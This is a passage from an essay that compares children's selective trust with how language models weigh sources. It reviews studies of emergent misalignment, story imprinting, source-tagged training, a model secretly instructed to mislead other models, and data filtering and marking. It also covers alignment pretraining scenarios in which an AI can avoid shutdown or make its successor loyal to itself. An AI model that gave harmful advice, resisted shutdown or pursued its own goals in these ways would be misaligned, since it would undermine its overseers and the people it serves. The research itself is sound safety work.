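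*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to tell characters apart. When models trained on harmful examples answered questionnaires in the roles of different people, they gave more extreme ratings, and their answers to the same question in the same role varied more. If this proposal is right, some of what looks like a new character may be a reduced ability to play characters.

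The misalignment also varies from question to question. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity in response to a question before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. This supports the view that fine-tuning builds on something already in the model, but it doesn't show whether that something is a character.

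The ease of the change matters more for the comparison with children than its exact mechanism. If post-training supplies the choice that pretraining lacks, a few thousand bad examples can partly undo it. The change is just as easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues almost entirely removed the misalignment caused by insecure code with about 120 examples of secure code, and training on a similar amount of good health advice left only 0.5% of answers misaligned. An assistant's character therefore depends heavily on its most recent training, whereas a child's values presumably don't change so much after a week with badly behaved friends.

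### Reading about villains and learning from them

Emergent misalignment usually comes from training a model to give bad answers itself. We also need to know whether merely learning to predict bad people is harmful, because models do this in pretraining.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on harmful medical, legal or security advice. This made 17% to 35% of the models' answers misaligned, compared with less than 0.5% after training on good advice. The researchers identified internal features that could cause the misalignment, then searched a million web documents for the text that activated those features most. They found recurring stories of villains, domination and harmful uses of power.

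When they fine-tuned models on those documents, however, the models didn't reliably become misaligned. Fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did have a clear effect. Either the question-and-answer form or the machine-written style seems to matter, but the experiment doesn't separate the two. If it is the form, the result supports the defender of the analogy, since learning to write about a villain would be much less harmful than learning to answer as one. But the test was far smaller than pretraining and began with models that already had an assistant's character.

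*Story Imprinting* (2026) shows that stories about other people can change how an assistant behaves. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person helps another. In 100 of them, the person asking for help becomes insulting, and the helper responds with subtly harmful advice. Afterwards, the assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which a user insulted it, and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave such advice in 0.9% of conversations with insults.

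In other stories, helpers gave good advice about spreadsheets, but their body language showed whether they enjoyed the work. When the model then had to choose between helping with a spreadsheet and offering emotional support, it chose the spreadsheet 66% of the time if the helpers had seemed to enjoy the work, and 16% if they had seemed to dislike it.

The Assistant copied some characters more than others. In one set of stories, helpful characters started talking about bees when someone told them not to do something, while dismissive characters started talking about crows. After training, the Assistant showed the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' in about 10%. This could explain why villains on the web had so little effect on the models that Vetter and colleagues trained, since villains don't much resemble a helpful assistant.

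These findings fit poorly with the persona selection model. A story about two people is not direct evidence of what the Assistant is like, and no familiar type of person talks about bees when told not to do something. Training seems able to give a new habit to a whole class of characters, as well as to select a character who already has it.

The tendency to copy helpful characters more than dismissive ones looks like the selectivity that pretraining was supposed to lack, and *Story Imprinting* reports a similar pattern in a model that had only been pretrained. But the tendency depends on a character's resemblance to the Assistant rather than on merit. When stories differed only in the university named on a helper's belongings, the Assistant picked up habits from people linked to elite universities 49.6% of the time, compared with 21.7% for the others. Children are selective in a similar way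 when they copy their own team regardless of what its members have done. The preference also failed to protect the Assistant from helpers who were pleasant until someone insulted them, much as a child's liking for kind people leaves her open to a charming adult with bad intentions.

The Assistant also learned from the less influential characters. When the researchers instructed it to be dismissive, it began to talk more about crows than bees. It had learned both habits and showed one or the other depending on the character it was playing.

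## Whether language models learn to discount unreliable sources

A model that tracks who is writing could still learn as much from an unreliable writer as from an expert. The children in Mangardich and Sabbagh's study discounted an ignorant speaker's words while learning them. To show the same selective trust, a model would have to discount unreliable sources during training, so that they affected its later answers less than reliable ones did. Developers don't design pretraining to have this effect, but it may arise anyway.

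### Training with reliable and unreliable tags

The idea comes largely from an experiment by Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They assigned random strings of letters as aliases to 4,000 famous people, then fine-tuned a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on short definitions that linked aliases to people. Each definition began with a tag that stood for its source. The tags were also random strings, so at the start nothing about them marked one source as more reliable than another.

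In the first stage, the model trained on definitions of aliases and, in separate documents, on questions and answers about those aliases. The answers always matched the definitions with one tag and never matched those with the other. In the second stage, the model trained only on definitions of new aliases. The table gives an example for each tag.

| | Reliable tag | Unreliable tag |
|---|---|---|
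| First stage, definition | xyz is Cleopatra | abc is Socrates |
| First stage, answers | xyz was a queen | abc lived in the UK |
| Second stage, definition only | bgn is Darwin | qwe is Curie |

When the researchers asked about the new aliases, the model was more likely to answer as if bgn were Darwin than as if qwe were Curie. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this difference, so it must have come from what the model had learned about the tags during the first. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the effect implicit meta-learning, because the model had learned how to learn from each source although the training wasn't designed to teach that. They describe the differences as small but significant, and averaged their main results over 20 runs. The gap was wider when they asked directly for the person's name than when they asked for facts such as occupation.

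The model learned to predict the wording of both kinds of definition equally well. The only difference was how much it used each kind to answer other questions. Similarly, children can remember an ignorant speaker's word without accepting it.

But the unreliable tag was wrong every time, so the model may simply have learned that it means "is not". The researchers then varied how often each tag matched the answers. The model ignored the tags when they carried no information, and they affected it more as they became more informative. It was sensitive to degrees of reliability, as four-year-olds are. When the tags were right 95% of the time, the model relied more on false definitions with the reliable tag than on true ones with the unreliable tag, even though it had trained on answers that showed which definitions were true. Three-year-olds likewise kept trusting their own teacher after she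 had misnamed four objects in a row.

In one inconsistent result, the model did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable tag when the researchers asked it directly for names. They can't explain this, though the reliable tag did do better when the model trained on both stages together. It is therefore unclear how much the model had learned to favour the reliable source, rather than only to discount the unreliable one.

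### How the difference might arise

Krasheninnikov and colleagues' main explanation is based on gradients. An example's gradient is the direction in which training on it would change the model's internal numbers. If a definition and a related question have similar gradients, learning the definition also makes the model better at answering the question. After the first stage, before the model had trained on any of the new definitions, those with the reliable tag had gradients more similar to those of their matching questions than definitions with the unreliable tag did.

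Training on small batches of examples is known to favour settings in which gradients point in similar directions, which may explain the difference. Consistent with this, the effect weakened with larger batches and practically disappeared when the model trained on all the data at once. But larger batches also made the model worse at the whole task, so this isn't strong evidence.

Alternatively, the model might store every definition and learn to retrieve only those from the good source when it answers. To test this, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal activity which tag had introduced an alias. The classifier failed on definitions in their usual word order, which suggests that the model doesn't retrieve the source when it answers. If so, the model discounts the bad source during training, and may keep no record of where a claim came from.

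*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets the effect instead as abduction, which is reasoning from evidence to its best explanation. The model would infer that a source is reliable because this explains why its statements fit the rest of the training data. This interpretation makes the effect sound more like a judgment about a source, but it redescribes the earlier results and adds no new evidence for them.

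The effect has appeared in several families of language model and in an image classifier, but only with artificial data. When researchers compared models of different sizes, it became noticeable at about a billion parameters and was stronger in larger models, so it could matter more in current systems. It is harder to say whether it happens in real pretraining, because the text there isn't tagged by source and authors are rarely right or wrong about everything.

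### Reliable for what?

In this experiment, a source was reliable if its statements helped the model predict other training text, which is not the same as being right about the world. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could mislead a model, because many documents repeat them and so seem to confirm each other. A child has some protection because she can see for herself that the thing on the table is a brush.

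A text's usefulness for prediction has even less to do with whether its values are good. A gangster's memoir may be an excellent guide to what other gangsters write, so a model could learn a great deal from it about how they think. Learning this wouldn't lead the model to reject or adopt their values. For a claim like "weak people deserve contempt", the training text offers only other people's opinions and no correct answer to check them against. So even if implicit meta-learning turned out to be common in pretraining, it would correspond to children's preference for accurate informants but not to their preference for kind ones.

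### Telling the model where a document came from

Developers usually remove information about a document's origin before pretraining. Restoring a source label, such as the website's address, might help a model learn which sources to rely on.

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Gao, Wettig and colleagues put web addresses before documents for the first 90% of training and left them out for the rest, so that the model would also work without them. After 160 billion tokens, a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests, compared with 55.7% for a model trained without addresses, which needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score.

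Replacing each address with either a random string or a short description of the document's topic worked just as well. Gao and colleagues conclude that the labels help mainly by grouping documents. They suggest that this might speed up learning either because the model learns to prioritise useful groups, or because it organises what it learns better without learning which groups are useful.

The random strings don't help us choose between these explanations, because the tags in the previous experiment were also random and the model still learned which one to rely on. The topic labels are better evidence, because "technology leader biography" doesn't identify a source, so trust in particular sources can't explain why this label helps.

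The labels also changed how the finished model answered. On a test of common-sense questions, it scored 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, 54.7% with no address and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. The model seems to have treated the address as a clue to what kind of text comes next, just as an ideal predictor gives a crank's answer when a crank appears to be writing. If it had only learned to discount text from 4chan, the address should not have made its answers worse.

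*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) compared different kinds of label on a model of similar size. With web addresses as labels, the model needed 60 billion tokens to match the test scores of an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. This gain appeared only when each test question came with five worked examples. Without the examples, the two models scored 46.9% and 46.7% after 100 billion tokens.

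Fan and colleagues also tried labelling each document with a score from 0 to 5 for educational quality. Of all the labels, this is the closest to a direct signal of which sources deserve attention, but it didn't speed up training at all. That counts against the idea that labels work by teaching a model which sources to trust, although the corpus was already of high quality, so the documents may have differed too little for the scores to help. Topic labels didn't help either, contrary to what Gao and colleagues found. Fan and colleagues also couldn't reproduce the benefit of the earlier training schedule, perhaps because they used different data and tests. There is therefore fairly good evidence that addresses help, but the findings about why are inconsistent.

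Labels can also do harm. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained small models on sentences from 32 artificial grammars. Five choices, each between two sets of rules, defined a grammar. Half of the training sentences had a label that named some or all of these choices. The researchers then gave each model the beginning of an unlabeled sentence and checked whether it could finish the sentence grammatically. The table shows how often it succeeded.

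| Choices the labels had named in training | First 5 symbols given | First 10 | First 25 | First 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One of five | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three of five | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| All five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

Models that had trained with detailed labels failed almost completely when they saw only five symbols. Higuchi and colleagues also tried to read the grammar from the models' internal activity, and found that these models had not identified it from so few symbols. A model that often gets this information from a label has less need to learn to infer it. If the same holds for real text, source labels could make a model worse at recognising an unreliable author from a short unlabelled passage, such as a message from a stranger.

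### One source or two

Researchers have also tested how trained models judge sources that appear in the prompt. These tests can't show how much a model learned from similar sources during training, but they are closer to the experiments with children.

In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) almost reproduce the contrast between one informant and two. They invented government agencies, crimes and disasters, then generated documents about them in the style of various sources, each with a matching web address. In one task, the only document that answered a question was a 4chan post, a piece of fan fiction or an unattributed conspiratorial text. They told the model to ignore untrustworthy sources and to say "I don't know" if it had nothing better. In another task, the model also saw a document from a reputable source, such as the *New York Times*, that gave a slightly different answer.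 The table shows the range of error rates across these sources.

| Model | Repeated the claim when nobody contradicted it | Failed to give the reputable source's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99–100% | 10–28% |
| o4-mini | 96–100% | 1–7% |
| o3 | 99–100% | 1–28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37–71% | 3–16% |

Vanderbilt and colleagues found that preschoolers, too, accepted an inaccurate informant's word mainly when nobody contradicted her. The models' errors are harder to justify, since their instructions included a warning. Some models may only have been reporting what the document said, as a child may politely repeat an adult's claim without believing it.

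All the models could identify the better sources when asked, but they didn't apply this in their answers. When asked what colour shirt Colin Powell was wearing, Gemini 2.5 Pro explained that the Reuters article was more trustworthy than the other one, but still answered that it didn't know. The five-year-olds in the Mido experiment showed a smaller gap between knowing who is reliable and acting on it. Models that reason at length before answering did better when two sources conflicted, apparently because they wrote down a judgment of each source first. But when summarising two conflicting sources, o3 included the unreliable one's information 41% to 56% of the time.

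Ahdritz and Kleiman attribute part of the problem to pretraining. Models see documents without their sources, so they have to tell the documents apart mostly by style. They also seldom see two accounts of the same thing side by side. Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that training with source labels might help, but the existing models trained this way are too small and have had too little post-training to test the idea.

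### What kind of source a model prefers

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, buildings and events. The researchers attributed each fact to an invented source and measured how much the attribution changed the probability of each answer. Models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and both over private individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers.

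Because the sources were invented, the models can't have remembered a particular newspaper's record. They must have learned, in pretraining or afterwards, that some types of source deserve more weight. Nothing in the test showed whether a source had been right before, so the preference resembles children's initial preference for adults over other children more than their response to the woman who called a brush a plate. In Jaswal and Neely's study, children dropped that initial preference once the adult had made mistakes. We would need a similar test to know whether models would do the same.

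Repeating a claim from a less credible source could also reverse the models' preference, although repetition by the same source adds no evidence. Schuster and colleagues reduced this repetition bias by up to 79.2% with further training, while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences. Developers can therefore strengthen source discounting on purpose, which could partly make up for the lack of a filter in pretraining.

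### Motives

A government agency's authority is mostly a sign of how much it knows. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models also consider a speaker's motives, using several experiments borrowed from research on adults. In one, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated a number and then saw another player's figure. The models moved their estimates further towards that figure when they had secretly observed the player's real answer than when the player had offered it as advice. They also moved further when the two players shared a reward than when they competed. By contrast, most five-year-olds in Stengelin's game believed a puppet that had an obvious reason to mislead them.

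Another experiment varied how close the speaker was to the listener, from a stranger to a lover, and how much the speaker would earn by recommending a product, from nothing to $1,000. Wu and colleagues compared the models' answers with a Bayesian theory in which a speaker cares about

λ × (listener's gain) + (1 − λ) × (speaker's own gain)

Here λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for someone purely selfish to 1 for someone purely altruistic. A large commission should therefore make a selfish speaker's praise much less convincing, but hardly affect a devoted friend's. GPT-4o's judgments correlated at 0.91 with this theory's predictions and at 0.94 with people's judgments. The reasoning models matched the theory less closely, with correlations of about 0.7 for o1 and about 0.3 for DeepSeek-R1.

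Wu and colleagues argue that the results contradict the worry that the way language models are trained keeps them from being vigilant. If so, sensitivity to motives doesn't require a mechanism that evolved to protect listeners from deception. But the stories stated the speaker's incentives outright. When the researchers used transcripts of 300 real sponsored segments from YouTube videos, the correlations fell below 0.2. A model's opinion of a product barely depended on its own ratings of how trustworthy the channel was and how much the channel gained from the deal. Asking the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlations to at most 0.31. Like young children, models seem to handle motives much better when somebody points them out.

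### Following bad advice

*Under the Influence* tests how well six models from 2026 judge an adviser when they have to act. The models had to download a game without catching a virus, choose a good deal among online listings or pick the code that would fix a security flaw. Working alone, they succeeded about 71% of the time. A second model, sometimes secretly instructed to mislead them, then offered suggestions. Bad advice lowered the success rate by an average of 40.6 percentage points, while good advice raised it by 19.9. There were only 24 tasks, so the results for individual models are rough, but all six did worse with bad advice.

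The models could distinguish bad advice from good. When the researchers asked them to rate each suggested action from −1 (harmful) to 1 (ideal), they gave misleading suggestions an average of −0.47 and helpful ones 0.54. These ratings don't prove that the models had detected the danger while they were acting, since the question may have prompted them to check for it. The researchers suspect, but didn't test, that post-training is partly responsible for the models' gullibility. Although it is meant to give models good judgment, it also rewards them for satisfying users and so may teach them to go along with others.

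Adding a warning that the advice might be manipulative recovered 18.1 of the lost points. A more elaborate method recovered 36.4. It asks the model what it would do without the advice, has it rate the suggested action separately, and keeps a running estimate of how useful the adviser is. If *v* is the rating and trust starts at 0.5, one suggestion changes it to

new trust = 0.5 + 0.5 × |*v*| × ((1 + *v*)/2 − 0.5)

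The model takes the advice only if its trust in the adviser exceeds its estimate of its own success rate. For a typical good suggestion, rated 0.54, trust rises only to 0.57, so a model that expects to succeed 70% of the time on its own would ignore the suggestion. Both methods made the models worse at using good advice, by 15.6 points for the warning and 17.2 points for the elaborate method, a loss that children who trust by default avoid.

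## Selecting the training data as a partial substitute

Language models discount bad sources unevenly, and mostly when somebody points them out. Developers don't have to depend on this discounting, because they choose the model's training text. If their choices have the same effect as a child's selectivity, then the argument's sixth premise, that nothing else in the making of a model fully makes up for the missing filter, is doubtful.

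There are four main ways to change what a model learns from, and a small addition to the pretraining loss shows how they differ:

loss = Σ −*w* × log P(next token | mark, preceding text)

Here *w* is the weight of the document that the token comes from. Ordinary pretraining gives every document a weight of 1 and adds no marks to the text. Developers can remove a document, which sets its weight to 0, add new documents, which adds terms to the sum, or give some sources more weight than others. They can also keep every document and put marks before some passages, labeling them good or bad.

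### Removing harmful documents

Most developers remove some harmful text before pretraining. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) describes two simple methods, lists of banned websites and lists of banned words. The first excludes documents by source and the second by content, and both can remove a lot of useful text. Developers also use classifiers, programs that score each document for harm. The filtering can still be fairly basic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, personal information, and sexual or otherwise unsuitable content, but postpones filters for individual kinds of harm until future models.

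Even a good filter can remove many harmless documents. Suppose that 2% of a million documents are harmful, and that a filter catches 90% of these and wrongly removes 5% of the rest. It would remove 18,000 harmful documents and 49,000 harmless ones.

| | Before filtering | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful documents | 20,000 | 18,000 | 2,000 |
| Good documents | 980,000 | 49,000 | 931,000 |

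The share of harmful documents falls from 2% to about 0.2%, but nearly three-quarters of the discarded documents are good. Good documents far outnumber harmful ones, so even a low error rate on them means discarding many. A stricter threshold would leave fewer than 2,000 harmful documents and discard more than 49,000 good ones.

Filters also remove some kinds of good documents more often than others. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, collected filtering methods from 55 technical reports and tested their effects. The filters reduced harmful content but made groups vulnerable to discrimination even more underrepresented. One likely reason is that people who describe being abused use many of the same words as their abusers. If so, a filter may remove some of the text that best shows why cruelty is wrong.

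*Safety Pretraining* (2025) tries to avoid such losses by rewriting harmful documents instead of only deleting them. The new versions keep the historical or scientific information and explain what is harmful about the original.

### When bad text makes a model easier to correct

Filtering works better against dangerous knowledge than against bad conduct. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that removing text related to biological threats produced models that lacked knowledge of those threats and were hard to retrain to have it. But models trained on text with toxic and other harmful content filtered out were sometimes easier to trick into misbehaving than models trained on unfiltered text, even after safety training. Some researchers suspect that a model has to understand bad behaviour to resist it. The difference also makes sense because a model can't easily work out facts about a pathogen for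 itself, but can presumably learn to be insulting from almost any large body of text.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested this by adding posts from 4chan to a clean corpus. They kept the amount of clean text constant and trained one-billion-parameter models on mixtures containing up to 25% 4chan. Then they tried several ways to make the models less toxic. The table shows the toxicity of the models' continuations of a set of prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

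| Correction | Clean text only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on preferred replies | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering means shifting the model's internal activity away from the direction that represents toxicity. Li and colleagues think it works better on the 4chan model because that model represents toxicity more distinctly. They define a feature's entanglement as

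entanglement of feature *i* = the largest |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| for any other feature *j*

where each *v* is the direction of a feature, scaled to length 1. An entanglement near 1 means that the model represents two features in almost the same direction, so suppressing one also disturbs the other. In a toy model, a rare feature became less entangled as the researchers added more examples of it.

Strong steering made both models worse at predicting ordinary text, and the 4chan model suffered more. It is fairer to compare strong steering of the clean model with medium steering of the 4chan model, because these did about the same damage. The 4chan model still did better, scoring 8.2 against the clean model's 19.8. The benefit was greatest with 10% 4chan data and shrank with more. These models are very small by current standards, so the best proportion for a large one could be quite different.

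The results support the view that a model can learn to predict bad people without becoming bad itself. They also complicate the comparison with a sheltered childhood, because the model trained on worse text behaved better after it was corrected.

### Adding examples of good behaviour

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, asked whether models come to behave like the AI systems described in their training text. They pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text in a last stage called midtraining. They trained one model on the ordinary corpus and another on the same corpus with most text about AI removed. They trained two more on the ordinary corpus plus documents written by other language models, which made up about 1% of the total. One of these two models was given documents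 about AI systems behaving badly, and the other was given documents about AI systems behaving well. The added documents took the form of research papers, news articles, lectures and science fiction, and explained why the AI hadn't chosen differently.

The filter was deliberately broad. It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents, and in midtraining it flagged a podcast transcript that was mostly an advertisement for a free networking course.

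To measure misalignment, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 scenarios based on texts about AI safety. Each scenario offers two actions, and the misaligned one would help an AI pursue any of many possible goals, for example by letting it avoid being shut down. In one scenario, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The researchers told the model being tested that it was an AI and asked it to pick a letter. The misalignment score is the percentage of times it picked the misaligned action, averaged over four wordings of the prompt with the options in both orders. Reversing the order matters because small models tend to favour one position.

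A set of 2,671 scenarios came from articles, essays and podcasts, and the added documents described similar situations. The other 1,503 came from a textbook, and the researchers wrote no matching documents for them. The last column of the table gives the four models' scores on the article scenarios after the same post-training.

| Text about AI in the corpus | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios | Article scenarios after post-training |
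|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% | 13% |

Adding good examples helped far more than removing text about AI. After post-training, the model with good examples still had a large advantage over the ordinary one, though it shrank from 36 percentage points to 22.

A model that chose at random would score 50%, so the ordinary model's starting score of 45% may mean it had little inclination either way. Guessing can't explain the score of 9%, but the model might have learned the answers to a particular kind of question. The researchers had generated an average of about 2,800 documents of each kind for every article scenario. The textbook results make simple memorisation unlikely, although the textbook scenarios have the same format and cover similar themes. Less closely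 matched examples worked much less well. Adding an AI companion to public-domain stories such as *Huckleberry Finn* didn't improve the model's choices in the same way.

The model trained with bad examples did better than the ordinary one after post-training, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that bad text can make a model easier to correct. But when Tice and colleagues added the bad examples only near the end of training, the models still scored about 45% after post-training. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once because of the cost, so chance might explain some of these differences.

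Good examples were also effective when added only in an extra stage that made up the last 1% of training. The score after post-training was then 15%, close to the 13% for examples spread throughout training. Good examples lowered average scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points, and they did not protect against emergent misalignment.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a test of the same documents on larger models, similar in size to o4-mini, which then received reasoning training but no safety training. On Tice's scenarios, the model trained on good examples again did best and the one trained on bad examples did worst, though the differences were smaller. On most tests of realistic conversations, these two models scored about the same, and both did at least as well as a model trained on neither. The three models showed no consistent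 difference when they had to carry out tasks.

This makes it harder to see the documents as role models. A child who benefited equally from stories about saints and thieves would presumably be learning something other than whom to copy. OpenAI suggests both kinds of document may make alignment failures more salient to the model, so that it learns good behaviour more efficiently in later training.

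### Midtraining on concern for animals

Tice's documents mostly concerned threats such as deception and the pursuit of power. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tried to teach a broader value, compassion for animals. They chose it partly because developers pay it little attention, which makes the effect of new training easier to isolate.

The researchers trained a model with eight billion parameters on roughly 2,500 synthetic documents, such as institutional reports. The documents presented concern for animals' welfare as part of doing a job well and as something that helpful AI systems naturally develop, without any instruction to care about animals. For comparison, the researchers trained another copy of the model on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. A second language model then marked both copies' answers to 26 questions about animals,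 using criteria such as whether the answer offered a less harmful alternative.

The copy trained on documents scored 77% and the other 40%. The document-trained copy had also learned from about 27 times as many relevant tokens, so the documents' form may not explain the gap. The gap shrank after 2,500 further examples of ordinary instructions, when the scores were 48% and 42%, and had almost disappeared after 5,000, when they were 52.2% and 51.7%. The effect of Tice's good examples lasted through much more post-training than this. Brazilek and Tidmarsh point out that they had trained a finished assistant, whereas Tice and colleagues had added their documents before any post-training.

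Models trained on text about animal welfare also showed more compassion towards humans than models trained on text about urban density, and the difference remained after ordinary fine-tuning. The test had only 15 questions, but the result suggests that a model can learn a value more general than the examples it was trained on.

The documents credited their findings to institutions that a program had picked from a list, and the researchers found that appeals to trusted institutions were especially effective. So developers can instil a value partly by using a model's deference to impressive sources. The same method would work for instilling a bad value.

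Midtraining can also affect what a model learns from later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing the models' intended values and behaviour, before any alignment fine-tuning. Two models given identical fine-tuning could then end up with different values, depending on which values their documents had described.

### Giving some sources more weight

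Developers usually adjust how much each source contributes to the corpus, as *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) notes. If a model reads an encyclopedia three times and a forum once, each encyclopedia page counts three times as much as each forum page. Removing duplicates is also a kind of weighting, because it stops someone from gaining influence by posting the same text on a hundred websites.

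Weights can also depend on a passage's content. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tried weighting each sentence by

*w* = exp(*R*/β)

where *R* is a score for how acceptable the sentence is and β sets how much the score matters. For offensive language, *R* was minus the probability that the sentence was toxic, according to a classifier. If β were 0.5, a sentence with a 10% probability of being toxic would get a weight of 0.82, and one with a 90% probability would get 0.17. The first would count about five times as much as the second. A borderline sentence loses some influence under this method, but the model still learns from it.

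### Marking text as good or bad

Korbak and colleagues compared weighting with several alternatives, including filtering and marking. To mark the text, they put one special token before each acceptable sentence and another before each unacceptable one. The model learned to predict both kinds of sentence. When the researchers later used it to generate text, they prompted it with the token for acceptable sentences.

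They tested these methods on offensive language, personal information and badly formatted computer code. Only marking gave one of the best trade-offs between good behaviour and general ability in all three cases. It reduced the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Marking the text throughout pretraining also worked much better than pretraining normally and introducing the marks afterwards. These models had only 124 million parameters, so the experiment matters now mainly for the work that followed it.

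Marking bad text lets a model learn from it without imitating it by default. Source labels can have a similar effect. Gao and colleagues found that their model wrote less toxic text when the prompt began with Wikipedia's address.

Later researchers gave the marks more content. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* kept every harmful document and inserted a short comment at a random point in each. A language model wrote the comments in the first person, judging the preceding text by a written set of values. It also commented on a similar amount of harmless text, so that the ideal assistant wouldn't appear only beside harmful material. Three-billion-parameter models trained on these comments were harder to trick into harmful replies than a model trained without the harmful documents. Those trained on the comments from the start also followed the written values better and made fewer misaligned choices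 in unfamiliar moral dilemmas.

Models trained on the comments only at the end of pretraining were just as hard to trick, but they made no better choices in the dilemmas. The advantage of starting early grew from about 4 percentage points to 19 when the researchers used a larger model and more text. Tice and colleagues found that late examples worked nearly as well as early ones, but their scenarios were closer to the training documents. Perhaps a model can learn specific answers late but needs longer to learn values that carry over to new situations. The early comments helped less when post-training used ordinary replies that didn't match the commentator's character.

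Choosing what to mark has much the same trade-off as choosing what to remove. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes putting a special token before hazardous sentences about biology, so that a model can learn from them but refuse to repeat them by default. Marking too much makes the model also refuse harmless questions, while marking too little leaves it able to repeat some hazardous material.

A model may also learn the bad behaviour and show it even when the mark is absent. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, invented a token for a "quarantine" mode and trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents describing AI systems that misbehaved in this mode and behaved well otherwise. They then fine-tuned the model on risky medical, financial and sports advice, telling it each time that it was in quarantine mode. When they tested it without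 the token, it gave misaligned answers to 21% of questions on those subjects, compared with 49% for a model not trained on the documents.

The separation was incomplete. Telling the model in ordinary English that it was "in quarantine mode", without the special token, raised the figure from 21% to 51%. Using more documents didn't reliably help. In a separate series of models, misaligned answers fell to 26% with 300 million tokens of these documents, then rose to 38% with 1.8 billion. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that models have trouble learning conditional statements from documents, so the examples of bad behaviour may influence them more than the condition attached to those examples. A simpler method, which openly instructs the model to give harmful advice during fine-tuning, worked at least as well.

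### Curation compared with a child's choices

A child decides for herself whom to believe, whereas developers choose the text a model learns from. They can't read hundreds of billions of tokens, so they usually leave the individual decisions to a classifier or another language model. A child's judgment is less consistent than a classifier's, but a classifier that misjudges one kind of text will do so throughout the corpus.

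Developers mostly make these decisions before the model learns anything from the text. A child can also judge a claim afterwards, as the five-year-olds did in the Mido experiment. To reverse a removal, developers have to train the model on the missing text. Decisions about marking are easier to change, because the model has learned from both kinds of passage and developers can switch which mark they use. But children don't always revise their judgments when they could, as three-year-olds' loyalty to their own teachers showed.

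The experiments on selective trust mostly test whether children judge the speaker, whereas most of the methods in this section judge the text. The main exception is lists of banned websites, which are cruder than a four-year-old's judgment because they exclude everything a site publishes. None of the experiments in this section rated authors by how often they had been right. Judging content does have an advantage for values, because a filter that recognises cruel opinions can remove them even when their author is charming. But a filter that detects only insults would miss a politely written case for cruelty.

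A child who rejects a claim can usually still say what it was. Filtering a claim out of the training data keeps the model from learning it at all, which is useful if the text explains how to make a weapon but less useful if it shows how people manipulate each other. Marking text as untrustworthy instead of removing it is closer to what children do, as long as the model still associates the mark with what it learned from that text.

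Developers are more like parents than like children. Parents choose many of the books a child reads and many of the people she spends time with, often before she can judge either herself. They may keep a violent film out of the house or arrange for her to see more of her grandparents. When an uncle says something cruel at dinner, they can tell her afterwards that he was wrong, much as developers can add comments to a harmful document.

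Parents know many of the people they are choosing between, but their control weakens as the child grows up and spends more time with friends. Developers know very little about most of the authors whose text they use, though they control nearly everything the model reads in training. This gives them more power to correct a bad influence but leaves fewer checks on their own mistakes. A child whose parents choose badly may still meet a teacher or a friend's family who treat people better, and may prefer to learn from them, whereas a model can't seek out text that its developers have left out.
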